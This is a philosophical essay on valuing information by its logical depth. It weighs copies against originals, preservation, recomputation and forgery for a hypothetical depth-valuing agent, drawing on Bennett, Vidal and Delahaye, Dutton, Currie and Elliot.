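Unlike the incentive under the sum, this reason for copying ends once there are enough copies for everyone who wants to read the work. Suppose a manuscript can have one reader a week, and one reader in a hundred goes on to write something new of depth 10. A single manuscript has 52 readers a year and leads to about one new work every two years. Each year, a hundred copies have 5,200 readers and lead to about 52 new works, which would add 520 to a serial total if the works were unrelated. If only 5,200 people a year want to read it, the hundred-and-first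 copy leads to no additional works. If everyone can read the same file online, a handful of copies may be enough.

The argument is weaker on a parallel machine, because most of those 52 works would not change the total. Copies would help only if they reached someone able to extend the deepest work.

The agent would have to estimate all this in advance, and Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that indirect effects make value harder to assess. Zenil is more critical, saying that defenders of depth can answer almost any counterexample by claiming that nobody can foresee how depth will grow, which he considers dogmatic and "not unlike religious arguments". An agent could likewise defend a disk full of duplicates by saying that each might one day find a reader. That defence is reasonable only if the agent can say roughly how many readers it expects and why the existing copies aren't enough.

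### Work saved for one reader and for many

Bennett's original idea, that a message is worth the work it saves its receiver, gives some guidance on which total to use.

For a single receiver, the best measure is the depth of the whole collection, not the sum of the depths of its objects. A navigator who already has an ephemeris saves no calculation by getting a second copy, but adding the depths separately would count its hundred years of planetary positions twice. A table of the tides would save the navigator some calculation, and the amount saved is the table's depth relative to what the navigator already has.

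Whether to use the serial or the parallel version depends on which resource the receiver is short of. Someone who calculates by hand, or pays for computing by the step, saves the total number of steps, so the savings from unrelated tables add up. Someone who has plenty of processors and cares only how soon the answers arrive saves no more than the time of the longest single calculation. Bennett writes that time, counted in machine cycles, is the resource "closest to the intuitive notion of computational work". The serial version is therefore the natural choice for measuring work saved in the ordinary sense. The sun's bulk is a weak objection to it, because nobody wants a table of every molecule in the sun.

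Copies can matter again when there are many receivers. Suppose the three shelves belong to three people who never meet. The person with the empty shelf would save 100 units of work by receiving the duplicate and only 10 by receiving the new work, as the sum implies. But if all three can read everything on one another's shelves, the duplicate saves them nothing, while the new work saves each of them 10 units. If a thousand people can read the new work online, it saves up to 10,000 units in total, even if there is only one copy.

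With many readers, we would sum depth over readers rather than over objects. For each reader, we would measure the depth of everything within reach, relative to what that reader already had. A copy would add to the total only if it gave someone access to something they lacked and would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

The last condition limits this sum. If a thousand navigators in the same port had no ephemeris, one of them would spend years calculating it, or they would share out the pages, and the rest would copy the result. Having an ephemeris therefore saves the group one calculation plus the time spent copying, so its value is again close to the depth of the whole. The full sum is right only for people who could not have copied from one another, such as navigators in ports that had no contact.

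## What would such an agent preserve, and what would it let go?

If the agent settles on the depth of the whole collection, counted serially, a spare copy adds next to nothing, so losing one of many copies should matter far less to the agent than losing the only one. Vidal and Delahaye offer the rule of thumb that destroying one of 100 copies of a book is less grave than destroying the last. If the book has a depth of 100 units and shares little with anything else, burning the last copy reduces the collection's depth by about 100 units, while burning one of the hundred reduces it only by the time it takes to write out a book.

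Bennett ended a 2013 talk by asking what civilisation ought to preserve, and tried out a similar idea, that whatever is complex, or "hard to replace", is valuable. On this view, it is especially bad to burn the last copy of a good book, or to wipe out what is left of a species or a human culture, because the complex information lost exists nowhere else.

Vidal and Delahaye apply this to endangered species. A common sparrow and one of the last few members of a rare species may be about equally deep, but only the rare animal's death brings its species closer to an irreversible loss. They also mention Noah, who had to save at least one couple of each species. One animal of each would have preserved most of the depth, since a single animal carries a whole genome. Noah needed both sexes so that the animals could breed and, unlike books on a shelf, replace their own losses.

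This reasoning doesn't require the agent to enjoy deep things. Vidal and Delahaye point out that someone may prefer an airport novel to a demanding one by a Nobel laureate, and still choose to save the laureate's novel if only one copy of each remained.

### How many copies are enough?

Suppose each copy of a work has a 0.1 chance of being lost in the next ten years, and losses are independent. The probability that all n copies are lost is then 0.1^n. For a work of depth 100, this gives the following figures.

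| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Expected depth saved | Added by the latest copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 99 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 99.99 | 0.09 |

Each further copy adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the hundredth adds about 10^(−97) units. If making and storing a copy uses resources that could have produced 0.5 units of new depth, the agent should stop at three. It should make only two more copies of a work a hundred times as deep, so even very deep works don't need many.

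Replacing lost copies matters more than starting with a few extra. If the agent replaces lost copies every ten years, three copies preserve the work for a century with probability 0.999^10, or about 0.99. If nobody replaces them, each copy has a 0.35 chance of lasting the century, and at least one of the three survives with probability about 0.72. The agent would need eleven copies without replacement to match three with it.

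These figures change if one event can destroy several copies. Suppose 0.02 of the 0.1 risk comes from a fire that would destroy everything in a building, and the rest affects copies one at a time.

| Copies | Chance of survival, each in its own building | Chance of survival, all in one building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.98 |

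Two copies in separate buildings are safer than a hundred in the same one. But distance alone doesn't make losses independent. A hundred files spread across several continents would all become useless at once if they depended on the same program and nobody could run it any more.

To make information last until the sun becomes a red giant, Bennett advises recording it in a durable digital medium and burying many copies in stable rock around the world, "as if it were nuclear waste". He thinks ordinary copying has already protected Shakespeare's works, the human genome and the Model T Ford so well that even a major asteroid impact would probably not destroy every copy. But he points out that before printing, major literary works could disappear even after being written down, performed and widely known.

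### What would it cost to compute it again?

Vidal and Delahaye say that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. Relative depth can measure this difficulty. If x is the lost object and R is everything that remains, the loss is D_s(x|R), the depth of x with R as free input. The loss is almost zero if R contains another copy. It may also be small if R contains a translation, a set of notes or a good enough theory.

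Vidal and Delahaye give a large table of prime numbers as their example of something no longer worth keeping. Compiling such tables was important, publishable work in the nineteenth century, but they say modern algorithms for testing and generating primes have tipped the right decision "from 'keep' to 'delete'", because a stored table now takes up space that something else could use.

A better algorithm or a faster computer could lead the agent to delete the table, but only the algorithm would change our estimate of the table's depth. If someone finds a quicker way to compute the table, it was never as deep as people thought. A faster computer performs the same number of steps in less time, so the table's depth stays the same even though recomputing it takes less time. An agent that valued depth for its own sake would have no reason to delete the table just because computers had become faster.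 Vidal and Delahaye's advice makes more sense if the agent cares about how long it would take to get the table back.

Recomputation time is also a poor measure for records that nobody could recompute. Once the last record of a million coin tosses is gone, no amount of work will recover it. Its relative depth is still tiny, because the definition counts only the running time of a program that already contains the tosses, not the difficulty of finding out what they were. A tiny depth may be right for coin tosses, since a program that needs a random string could use a different one just as well, as Delahaye and Vidal (2016) observe in *Organized Complexity*.

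But a parish register is also mostly arbitrary, computationally. No short rule generates its names and dates, and a program that lists them can print them at once, so the register has little depth. An agent that cared only about depth could burn a town's last register with little regret, although historians could never replace it. Destroying the last copy of a novel also loses many arbitrary choices, and the novel's depth doesn't measure that part of the loss.

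Some objects are worth keeping because they make others quick to recompute. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* calls an object "wise" if it is deep and a large, interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it. One of Bennett's examples is a table that answers every case of an NP-complete problem, a type of puzzle to which many other hard puzzles can be reduced. Without the table, all of those puzzles would again take a long time to solve. If the agent has room for only one of two equally deep objects, it should probably keep the wise one.

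Sometimes it may be enough to preserve an object's function. Vidal and Delahaye note that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers, because later machines can do the same operations, and that losing the design of Galileo's telescope would be a limited loss now that better telescopes exist. This is reasonable if the agent values what telescopes do, but if it ranks outcomes by depth, a better telescope helps only to the extent that its own structure makes up for what the old one contained.

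### Could it keep only the program?

The agent could save a lot of space by deleting a deep object and keeping its minimal program. For the 1,000-block hash chain, it would store the rules and the filler, then search for the winning numbers again whenever someone wanted the chain. But the minimal program is shallow, so by the agent's own measure it would have given up the chain's depth and kept only a way to produce it.

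There are also options in between, if we treat the rules and the filler as already available.

| What the agent stores | Extra bits | Hashes needed to rebuild the chain | Depth of what it stores, at 2,000 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole chain | 640,000 | None | 262 million hashes |
| The 1,000 winning numbers | About 20,000 | About 1,000 | About 262 million hashes |
| Each number's remainder when divided by 4 | 2,000 | About 262 million | None |
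| Nothing more | 0 | 1.05 billion | None |

The list of winning numbers is the best thing to keep. It takes up about 1/32 of the space of the whole chain and keeps practically all the depth, because a short program can rebuild the chain from it almost at once. Compressing the list further means deleting results of the search and having to repeat some of it.

Repeating the work may still be acceptable for something people rarely want. Discarding the chain saves space, and if nobody asks for it in a century, the agent never has to run the search. But if ten people ask and nobody keeps the result, the agent has to compute more than ten billion hashes. Software caches handle the same problem by keeping results that are used often and discarding the others.

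A short program also takes little space to store, so an agent could keep one or two copies of the finished chain and hundreds of copies of the rules as backups. If the finished copies were lost, the depth would be lost only until the agent had rerun the search. This works only when someone knows a short program. Nobody knows one for most books and organisms, and no general method could confirm that a given program was the shortest.

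### One pull-tab

All of this assumes that permanently losing a deep object greatly reduces the depth of the whole. Bennett's example of a beer-can pull-tab suggests that it often doesn't, because he thought the tab had probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as the civilisation that made the tab.

Seth Lloyd, the physicist behind thermodynamic depth, asked Bennett whether the tab was as complex as that civilisation. Bennett said this depended on how much of the world's history was plausibly needed to produce the can, and on the type of computer. On a parallel machine, the civilisation would be deeper only if it contained objects that were not plausible by-products of a society that makes beer cans. On a serial machine, the gap might be wider, because every process that left evidence in the civilisation but wasn't needed to make cans would add to its depth.

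An agent that maximised the depth of the whole could therefore put one pull-tab in a vault and let everything else go with hardly any change in the total. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* makes the general point that a small fragment of a deep system can contain evidence of the system's entire depth, just as a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution.

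The hash chain gives an exact version of this. Suppose each hash is 256 bits long and the program again gets the rules and the filler as free input. The last block contains the hash of block 999, and the only way to find that hash from the rules is to search for the first 999 blocks in order. A program that skips the search must contain about 256 bits that a shorter program could derive by searching.

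| What the agent keeps | Size in bits | Depth at 100 bits of significance | Depth at 300 bits of significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole chain | 640,000 | 978 million hashes | 852 million hashes |
| The last block | 640 | 978 million hashes | None |

At a significance level of 100 bits, the agent could delete 99.9 per cent of the chain and lose no measured depth at all.

Raising the significance level to 300 bits makes the last block shallow, because a program may then print it directly. So one reply is that the agent should demand more evidence, which a bigger collection can provide. This works for a 640-bit block but less well for natural relics, because a genome can be billions of bits long. A level high enough to exclude every genome would also make the individual books in most libraries shallow.

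### What would the relic leave out?

Bennett told the physicist Joel Lebowitz that the Alhambra is deeper than the tab. His reason was that the Alhambra may contain evidence of causal processes that aren't needed to make beer cans and are unlikely to be a side effect of a society that makes them.

How much this helps depends on the sizes involved. Suppose the history behind the tab has a depth of 1,000 units, and a thousand works each add one unit of unrelated computation. On a serial machine, the tab alone has a depth of 1,000 and the full collection 2,000, so keeping only the tab loses half. On a parallel machine, the full collection has a depth of 1,001, so the loss is about 0.1%. Even an agent that measures depth on a serial machine wouldn't need to keep whole cities, because it could keep one relic of each process and discard the other objects that the same processes explain.

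This conclusion is hardest to accept when it is applied to people. Bennett worried in 2013 that his proposal might make many people's happiness scarcely more valuable than one person's, just as many copies of a good book are scarcely more valuable than one. He replied that people's experiences differ so much that they hardly overlap. He argued that the bombing of Hiroshima destroyed in a few seconds private thoughts and social relationships that nobody could have recovered, even in principle, from the rubble and the survivors' memories. When someone in the audience asked whether each tree was unique too, he guessed that the individuality of experience fades somewhere between humans and bacteria.

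The claim about experience is plausible, but it concerns information more than depth. Two people's memories can have almost nothing in common and still add little depth to a world that already contains evidence of human evolution. Eighty years is about a fifty-millionth of the roughly four billion years that life has existed. Years are only a rough guide to computing steps, and a brain may perform a great many steps in eighty years. But on a parallel machine, a second life lived alongside the first adds no depth unless it took more steps. To protect people as Bennett wants, the agent would have to count each person separately or value what is unique in a life for some reason other than its depth.

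Measuring a loss by the computation needed to reverse it deals with the relic better. Anyone who has only the last block must search again to recover the full chain, and the chain's depth relative to that block is still almost 978 million hashes. The pull-tab likewise doesn't give anyone a practical way to rebuild a library. So an agent that judged each deletion by how much computation it would take to undo would keep the chain, even though the chain adds no depth beyond that of its last block.

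This changes what the agent values, though. Total depth measures work that left evidence somewhere, while the relative depth of a lost object measures work that someone would have to redo, even if the surviving relics already prove that someone did it once. The two can differ by the object's whole depth, so an agent has to choose between them before it deletes anything.

Vidal and Delahaye could also appeal to the future, since their ethics is that depth should grow, and a pull-tab doesn't help it grow. They argue the same way about politics. If a dictatorship and a democracy were equally complex now, they say we should ask which was likely to produce more complexity, and they think democracies would.

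This reply fills a gap in the theory. Delahaye and Vidal accept that a body at the moment of death has almost the same computational content as it had while alive, because it has the same complex history. An agent that looked only at present depth would therefore have almost no reason to prefer a living person to a well-preserved corpse. An agent that valued future depth would prefer the living person, because only the living person can write another book. It would also prefer a bacterium to a pull-tab, because the bacterium can reproduce and evolve.

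But valuing future depth gives the agent a reason to keep old works only if they may lead to new ones. Vidal and Delahaye argue that it is hard to judge in advance which works will. Non-Euclidean geometry had no practical use until relativity, and parts of arithmetic had none until modern cryptography. These examples justify caution, but nearly any object might prove useful one day, and an agent with limited storage still has to delete something.

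### Choosing without being able to measure

The agent also can't calculate depth, so it could never prove that an object was shallow and therefore safe to discard. Vidal and Delahaye accept that depth is uncomputable and hope for useful approximations.

Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010), in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, estimated the logical depth of digital images by compressing them as far as they could and timing their decompression. The compressed file stands in for the minimal program. They timed decompression because it corresponds to producing an object from a short program, whereas compression corresponds to finding that program.

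They tested 56 black-and-white pictures, each 600 pixels square, using the PNG format and two programs that shrink PNG files further. To reduce timing errors, they switched off most background processes, warmed up the processor and averaged at least 30 runs, with the pictures in a different random order each time. The times separated the pictures into eight groups. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals ranked highest. Random pictures, which compressed size alone had ranked near the top, came near the bottom, next to blank ones.

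That ranking agrees with most people's impressions, but the differences in time were small. The slowest picture took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest, whereas the largest compressed file was about 160 times the size of the smallest. Some sudden jumps in the timings seemed to come from the compression program's choice of methods, not from the pictures.

The choice of compressor can reverse the result. In an earlier test, Zenil and colleagues used a simple program that replaces runs of identical pixels with a pixel and a count. As they inserted larger white blocks into a random picture, the picture took less time to decompress, so the purely random picture would be the deepest by that measure.

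Decompression time is not in general a lower bound on logical depth, though Zenil and colleagues call it one. If the compressed file is close to minimal, another near-minimal program may be faster, so the time is an upper bound. If the file is far from minimal, its running time may have little to do with depth. An ordinary compressor cannot detect the rules of the hash chain. It would compress the repeated filler, store the hashes and numbers almost verbatim, and unpack them quickly. An agent relying on it would mistake the chain for noise and might delete it.

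The agent could also make the opposite mistake and keep worthless files, if someone deliberately made them slow to decompress. Zenil and colleagues generated a hundred pictures by drawing more and more straight lines at random on a white background. Decompression times rose at first, then fell as the lines filled the picture with black. The pictures in the middle of the series therefore scored higher, even though a short program supplied with random numbers can draw such lines very quickly. Making a picture bigger also works, because decompression time grew in proportion to size for both blank and random images.

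An agent that let people submit their own programs would be even easier to fool. A program can count to a trillion and then print 1,000 zeros. Delahaye and Vidal explain that this doesn't make the zeros deep, because a shorter program prints them much faster. The agent would have to look for that shorter program itself, and in less obvious cases it might not find one.

Zenil and colleagues suggest using several compressors and ranking one object above another only if all of them agree. This would catch files designed to exploit one compressor's quirks, but it wouldn't save the hash chain, since every common compressor would miss its pattern.

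None of these tricks makes an object deeper. A forger can raise a file's decompression time by adding a few random lines or some extra pixels, but the slow growth law explains why depth is much harder to fake. To give a new file the depth of a billion-hash search, the forger has to do a comparable amount of computing, start with something already deep, or be extraordinarily lucky. An agent that could measure depth exactly would not be fooled by quickly made noise, though it would still accept a copy of the chain from someone who had never computed a hash.

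## Is an agent that values depth valuing history at all?

The agent is mistaken to accept the copyist's chain only if it wanted a chain whose maker had computed the hashes. Vidal and Delahaye seem to want something like that, since they conclude that the intrinsic value their ethics measures is "the history of non-trivial steps that have occurred to produce an object". But the copyist's chain is as deep as the original even though the copyist computed no hashes, so depth does not count the steps that occurred.

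The confusion begins where they explain why depth suits an ethics. They write that an object has more value the longer it took to appear, assuming there was no simpler way to obtain it. They then restate this as the claim that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. The two claims imply different values for a copy whose original is gone. That copy appeared in a fraction of a second, but if it were lost too, rebuilding it would take a billion hashes.

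When history and structure conflict, Vidal and Delahaye usually favour structure. They reject emergy, the solar energy that went into making a thing, as a general measure of complexity, partly because an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to produce but isn't particularly complex. They give history more weight when they discuss art. They say that we value a work for its novelty as well as its rich structure, and a copy has the same structure without being new. They also suggest that a minimalist work with little computational content of its own may have some in the new relations it creates between itself and the world. A plain white canvas is as shallow in a gallery as in an art shop, so its depth can't explain what those relations add.

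### The case for structure alone

Vidal and Delahaye could remove the tension by dropping "have occurred" and valuing the steps that anyone would need to produce the object. This fits Bennett's idea that a message is worth the work it saves its receiver. Someone who has only the rules and the filler avoids the whole search by receiving the hash chain, whether the sender searched for it, copied it or guessed it.

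People already think this way about spare parts. Carrara and Soavi discuss a definition by Tzouvaras under which two objects are replicas if each can replace the other in any assembly of parts. A clockmaker with two such gears has no reason to care which one the factory made first.

Currie (1998), in *Works as physical objects*, suggests that if people often made exact copies of paintings, the originals would come to seem no more essential than the handwritten manuscripts of novels. They might still fetch high prices for their personal and historical interest, as manuscripts do. If he is right, some of our respect for original paintings comes from the difficulty of copying them exactly.

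An agent that valued only structure would still use history as evidence. It can't measure depth directly, so a log of the search would be some evidence that the hash chain is deep. Likewise, a navigator who hasn't checked the figures in an ephemeris has more reason to trust it if it came from someone who did the calculations.

False histories harm such an agent by corrupting its evidence. In *Artistic Crimes*, Denis Dutton describes how this seems to have happened with van Meegeren. His first fake Vermeer was plausible, and each later one contained more of his own mannerisms. The change was so gradual that the fakes critics had already accepted made the next one look genuine. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that undetected forgeries may do much more harm than philosophers have recognised, because most have considered only the harm centred on the forged work. An exact duplicate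 of a real Vermeer would do less of this damage, since it would not mislead anyone about how Vermeer painted.

### Valuable or merely expensive?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo opens a 1994 essay, also called *Measuring complexity*, by asking whether complexity is valuable or costly. He compares a California condor with a cow. Both are deep, because evolution took a very long time to produce their DNA. Replacing the last condor would cost far more than replacing the billionth cow, but the cow is more useful to someone who wants a meal or a jacket. Szabo concludes that depth sometimes goes along with value, but that it objectively measures cost. He thinks calling something valuable just because it is expensive is a trap similar to Marx's labour theory of value.

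The comparison is closer than Szabo makes it. Marx counted only the labour that a product normally requires, so a slow weaver's cloth was worth no more than a fast weaver's. Depth similarly leaves out wasted steps. A cruder theory would value the steps that "have occurred", making the slow weaver's cloth worth more. Valuing the steps required avoids that result, but it doesn't answer Szabo's objection, because cloth that nobody wants may require just as much labour.

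Vidal and Delahaye distinguish ethical value from market value, noting that a lethal weapon can be expensive without having much ethical value. This doesn't answer him either, since his objection applies to the computation something requires as well as to the money it costs.

Szabo explains why deep things are often useful. A part that evolution or a designer has worked out for one purpose is more likely to serve another. Simple tools are also better than complicated ones, other things being equal, and finding the simplest design that works can take a lot of computation. These are good reasons to look for uses in deep objects, but they don't show that depth is worth having in an object with no use.

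### A work as an achievement

Dutton gives a reason to care about what actually happened. He imagines a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the recording. The recording sounds the same as before, but no pianist achieved what Smith was admiring.

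Dutton argues that every work of art is partly a performance, in which someone solves problems within limits. On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. Naming the wrong artist is often less serious. If Shelley turned out to have written certain stanzas attributed to Keats, we wouldn't have to change our opinion of them much. But a musician who promises an improvisation and plays a carefully prepared piece misleads the audience, even if the musician wrote all of it.

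Achievement in this sense differs from an amount of work because it depends on what the maker had to overcome. When Dutton presented an early draft, the philosopher Kendall Walton commented that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God. Depth doesn't depend on the maker. A chain of a billion hashes would take far more than a lifetime to compute by hand, while a computer can do it easily, but the chain would be equally deep either way.

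A perfect copy of a Vermeer is an achievement in copying. Dutton says van Meegeren's achievement was "far from negligible", though it could never be the same sort as Vermeer's. But Dutton's complaint about misrepresentation doesn't apply to a correctly labelled copy. We can admire a pianist's playing through a recording, and we could presumably admire how Vermeer solved his problems through an exact copy. The achievement view therefore gives us less reason to prize the original canvas than it first appears to.

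It does exclude accidents. Dutton borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people enjoy an object as a primitive artefact and then learn that it is "an accidental natural product". They can still call it angular or fragile, but Dutton thinks they can no longer call it witty or economical. *History and Value* discusses a real case, in which objects from the Wilkes Formation that passed for fossil dung may be silt and clay forced into hollow wood and through knotholes. Nobody regarded the dung as an achievement, but learning of the other origin still changes how people appreciate the objects.

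The achievement view and the view that values only the first object of its kind disagree about independent re-creation. If only the first object counts, someone who finishes the hash chain a day after the first searcher has made nothing special, even if neither knew of the other. On the achievement view, both deserve credit for the search. Pierre Menard would also deserve credit, but for a different achievement from Cervantes's, because he was a twentieth-century Frenchman trying to produce the words of a Spanish novel he had already read.

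Dutton complicates this in a note citing the musicologist Leonard Meyer, who held that some things can be done again but not "achieved again". Beethoven's late style was a discovery, Meyer wrote, and anyone who comes later can only imitate it. That seems fair to a composer who has heard Beethoven, but too harsh on one who hasn't. The second searcher never saw the first chain and so isn't imitating anyone either.

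### The path to a work

In *An Ontology of Art*, Currie (1989) argues that every work of art is a type of action. Roughly, the action is arriving at a certain structure, such as a sequence of notes, by a certain path of problems and decisions, which he calls the work's heuristic. Still, he holds that even a painting may have many instances equal in status to the "authentic" one. On this view, a correct copy lacks nothing that matters to the work, because the path belongs to the work and the copy is another instance of it.

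The path matters more for re-creations. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art works, ontology of* (1998), also by Currie, imagines a twentieth-century composer, Jones, who writes the score of Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without knowing that it exists. Structuralists, who identify a musical work by its notes and instruments, say Jones has composed the same work, while contextualists say he has composed a different one. His sonata may reflect the influence of Brahms and express outrage at atonal music, which Beethoven's can't do.

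A structuralist can reply that originality and influence are features of the act of composing, so there are two acts but only one work. Currie answers that this needs a principled way to tell features of the act from features of the work. If only the sound belongs to the work, for example, it no longer matters which instrument the performer uses, although most structuralists think it does. A structuralist can also reply that originality depends on context, much as velocity depends on a frame of reference. The same sonata could then be original in Beethoven's context but not in Jones's. Currie thinks this reply also needs a principled way to tell which features depend on context, but he leaves open whether someone could supply one.

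An agent that values depth can attribute whatever follows from the bits to the object and everything else to the act that produced it. It can then praise the searcher while valuing the copyist's chain as much as the searcher's, without contradicting itself. Vidal and Delahaye similarly say that killing someone is bad whether or not the killer meant to, and that responsibility is a separate question. This distinction makes the agent consistent, but doesn't show that it is right to give the act no value.

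### Dunes that somebody put back

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* makes the strongest case for keeping the particular object. In his example, a company wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a mineral, and promises to restore them afterwards. Elliot supposes that nobody could tell the restored dunes from the old ones. He argues that something would still be missing, because we value wild places partly for having a long past that people did not shape.

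Elliot compares this with a fragile sculpture that stands where the local council wants to lay sewer pipes. The council offers its owner a replica that not even an expert could tell from the original. He thinks the owner could reasonably refuse to accept it as full compensation. He adds that if someone secretly swapped his Vermeer for a perfect replica, he would lose something of value without knowing it.

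An engineer might object that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this begs the question, because it rules out any value that depends on past events. He is right, but his examples show only that valuing an object's origin can be reasonable. An agent that doesn't care about origins hasn't made a logical mistake.

Elliot also values something quite different from effort in nature. Engineers in the United States moved about two kilometres of a creek to make way for a road, and rebuilt its bends, boulders and vegetation. That took more human work than leaving the creek alone, but Elliot thinks the work spoils it. He also describes an owner who stops treasuring a beautiful carving after learning that someone committed murder to get the bone. An object's past can therefore make it less valuable, whereas more depth can only count in its favour.

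A forest that grows back by itself after mining is the closest case in nature to an independent re-creation. Elliot finds this less objectionable, but thinks the damage has still broken the new forest's continuity with the old one. If lightning assembled a forest by chance, the way it assembles a man in the Swampman thought experiment, no human would have interfered, but the trees would have no history of growth.

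*Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature* (Light, 1998) rejects the analogy with art forgery. Light thinks Elliot's paper instead supports a distinction between two kinds of restoration, one of which he calls malicious. Repairing damage that has already happened does seem different from promising a repair to get permission to do the damage. Elliot accepts that a restored place has some value, and that naturalness is only one of the things that make a place valuable.

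| What the agent values | Perfect copy | Independent re-creation | Lucky accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Equal to the original | Equal to the original | Equal to the original |
| Being the first object | Missing | Missing | Present only if it came first |
| Achievement (Dutton) | An achievement in copying, though it may show the original one | The re-creator's own achievement | No achievement |
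| The path to the work (Currie) | Another instance of the same work | The same work only if the path was the same | No path |
| Continuity with a particular past (Elliot) | Missing | Missing | Missing |

### Three choices for the agent

The agent could treat a copy as equal to the original. It would then not need to know which file came first, though records might still help it estimate depth. After checking that the copy matched the original in every bit and was stored as safely, it could delete the original without losing anything it values.

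An agent that values depth should be more careful with physical objects, because a copy may leave out something the agent later needs. If the museum had photographed *Disciples at Emmaus* and burned the canvas, Keisch would have had no lead pigment to test.

A second option is to keep depth and add a separate term for actual history:

value = depth + λ × (hashes that the maker of this particular object computed),

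where λ sets how much the agent cares about past work. The original chain has a depth of 262 million hashes at 2,000 bits of significance, and its maker computed 1.05 billion. With λ = 0.1, it is worth 262 + 105 = 367 million and the copy 262 million. The independent re-creation also scores 367 million, while the lucky accident scores only about 262 million.

If the agent measures the depth of its whole collection, deleting the original after copying it loses the 105 million but almost no depth. The agent should delete the original only if it can use the space for something worth more than what it loses.

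The formula needs two changes. The agent should count no more hashes than an efficient search would take, because otherwise a careless searcher who computed a trillion hashes would get a score of about 100 billion for the same chain. The formula would also need to give negative scores to histories like that of the bone carving.

The agent must also know the history of each particular object, which is difficult to certify. If it mixed up two identical files and deleted one at random, it would have an even chance of losing the 105 million and no way to find out whether it had. For digital files, it isn't clear what counts as the particular object. A computer normally writes a new copy of the bits when it saves a file from memory to disk, so the file on the searcher's own disk may already be a copy.

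The agent could avoid this problem by crediting the history to the content, so that every copy descended from the search shares the credit. This is closer to Currie's view than to Elliot's, and it makes deleting the original harmless as long as a copy survives. *This is not Art* (Bárány 2013) gives the example of a theory on which Mondrian's *Broadway Boogie-Woogie* is a type of action and could survive the burning of any canvas. A lucky accident would get no credit, because it doesn't descend from a search.

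The agent would still have to decide which history a copy belongs to when two people have produced the same content. The philosopher Peter Lamarque imagines two poets, White and Black, who independently write identical poems. Their publisher prints 500 sheets before deciding which will go into whose book. A cleaner takes a spare sheet from a bin and frames it. Lamarque thinks nothing in the sheet's history determines whose poem it is, so the reader decides. *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* objects that the poem on the sheet might be neither poet's, because the sheet doesn't have the right relation to either. Even a complete record of where the sheet had been wouldn't settle this, so the agent would need a rule for assigning histories as well.

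The third option is to value the process and give the product no value of its own. The agent would need to observe the work or have reliable records of it, and to decide which steps to count. If it counted every step, it would value the work of a machine that computed a billion hashes and then printed a 0. If it counted only the steps that the product required, it would again be valuing something close to depth.

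Destroying the original, or even every copy, wouldn't undo the work. Dutton mentions the Malagan of New Ireland, elaborate carvings that people discard after using them once. An agent that valued only the making could treat its whole library the same way, keeping a book only if it might lead someone to write another. It might even delete the hash chain so that somebody had to search for it again, unless it agreed with Meyer that repeating an achievement is not a new achievement. Vidal and Delahaye could hardly accept valuing only the making, since their first imperative is to preserve what already exists.
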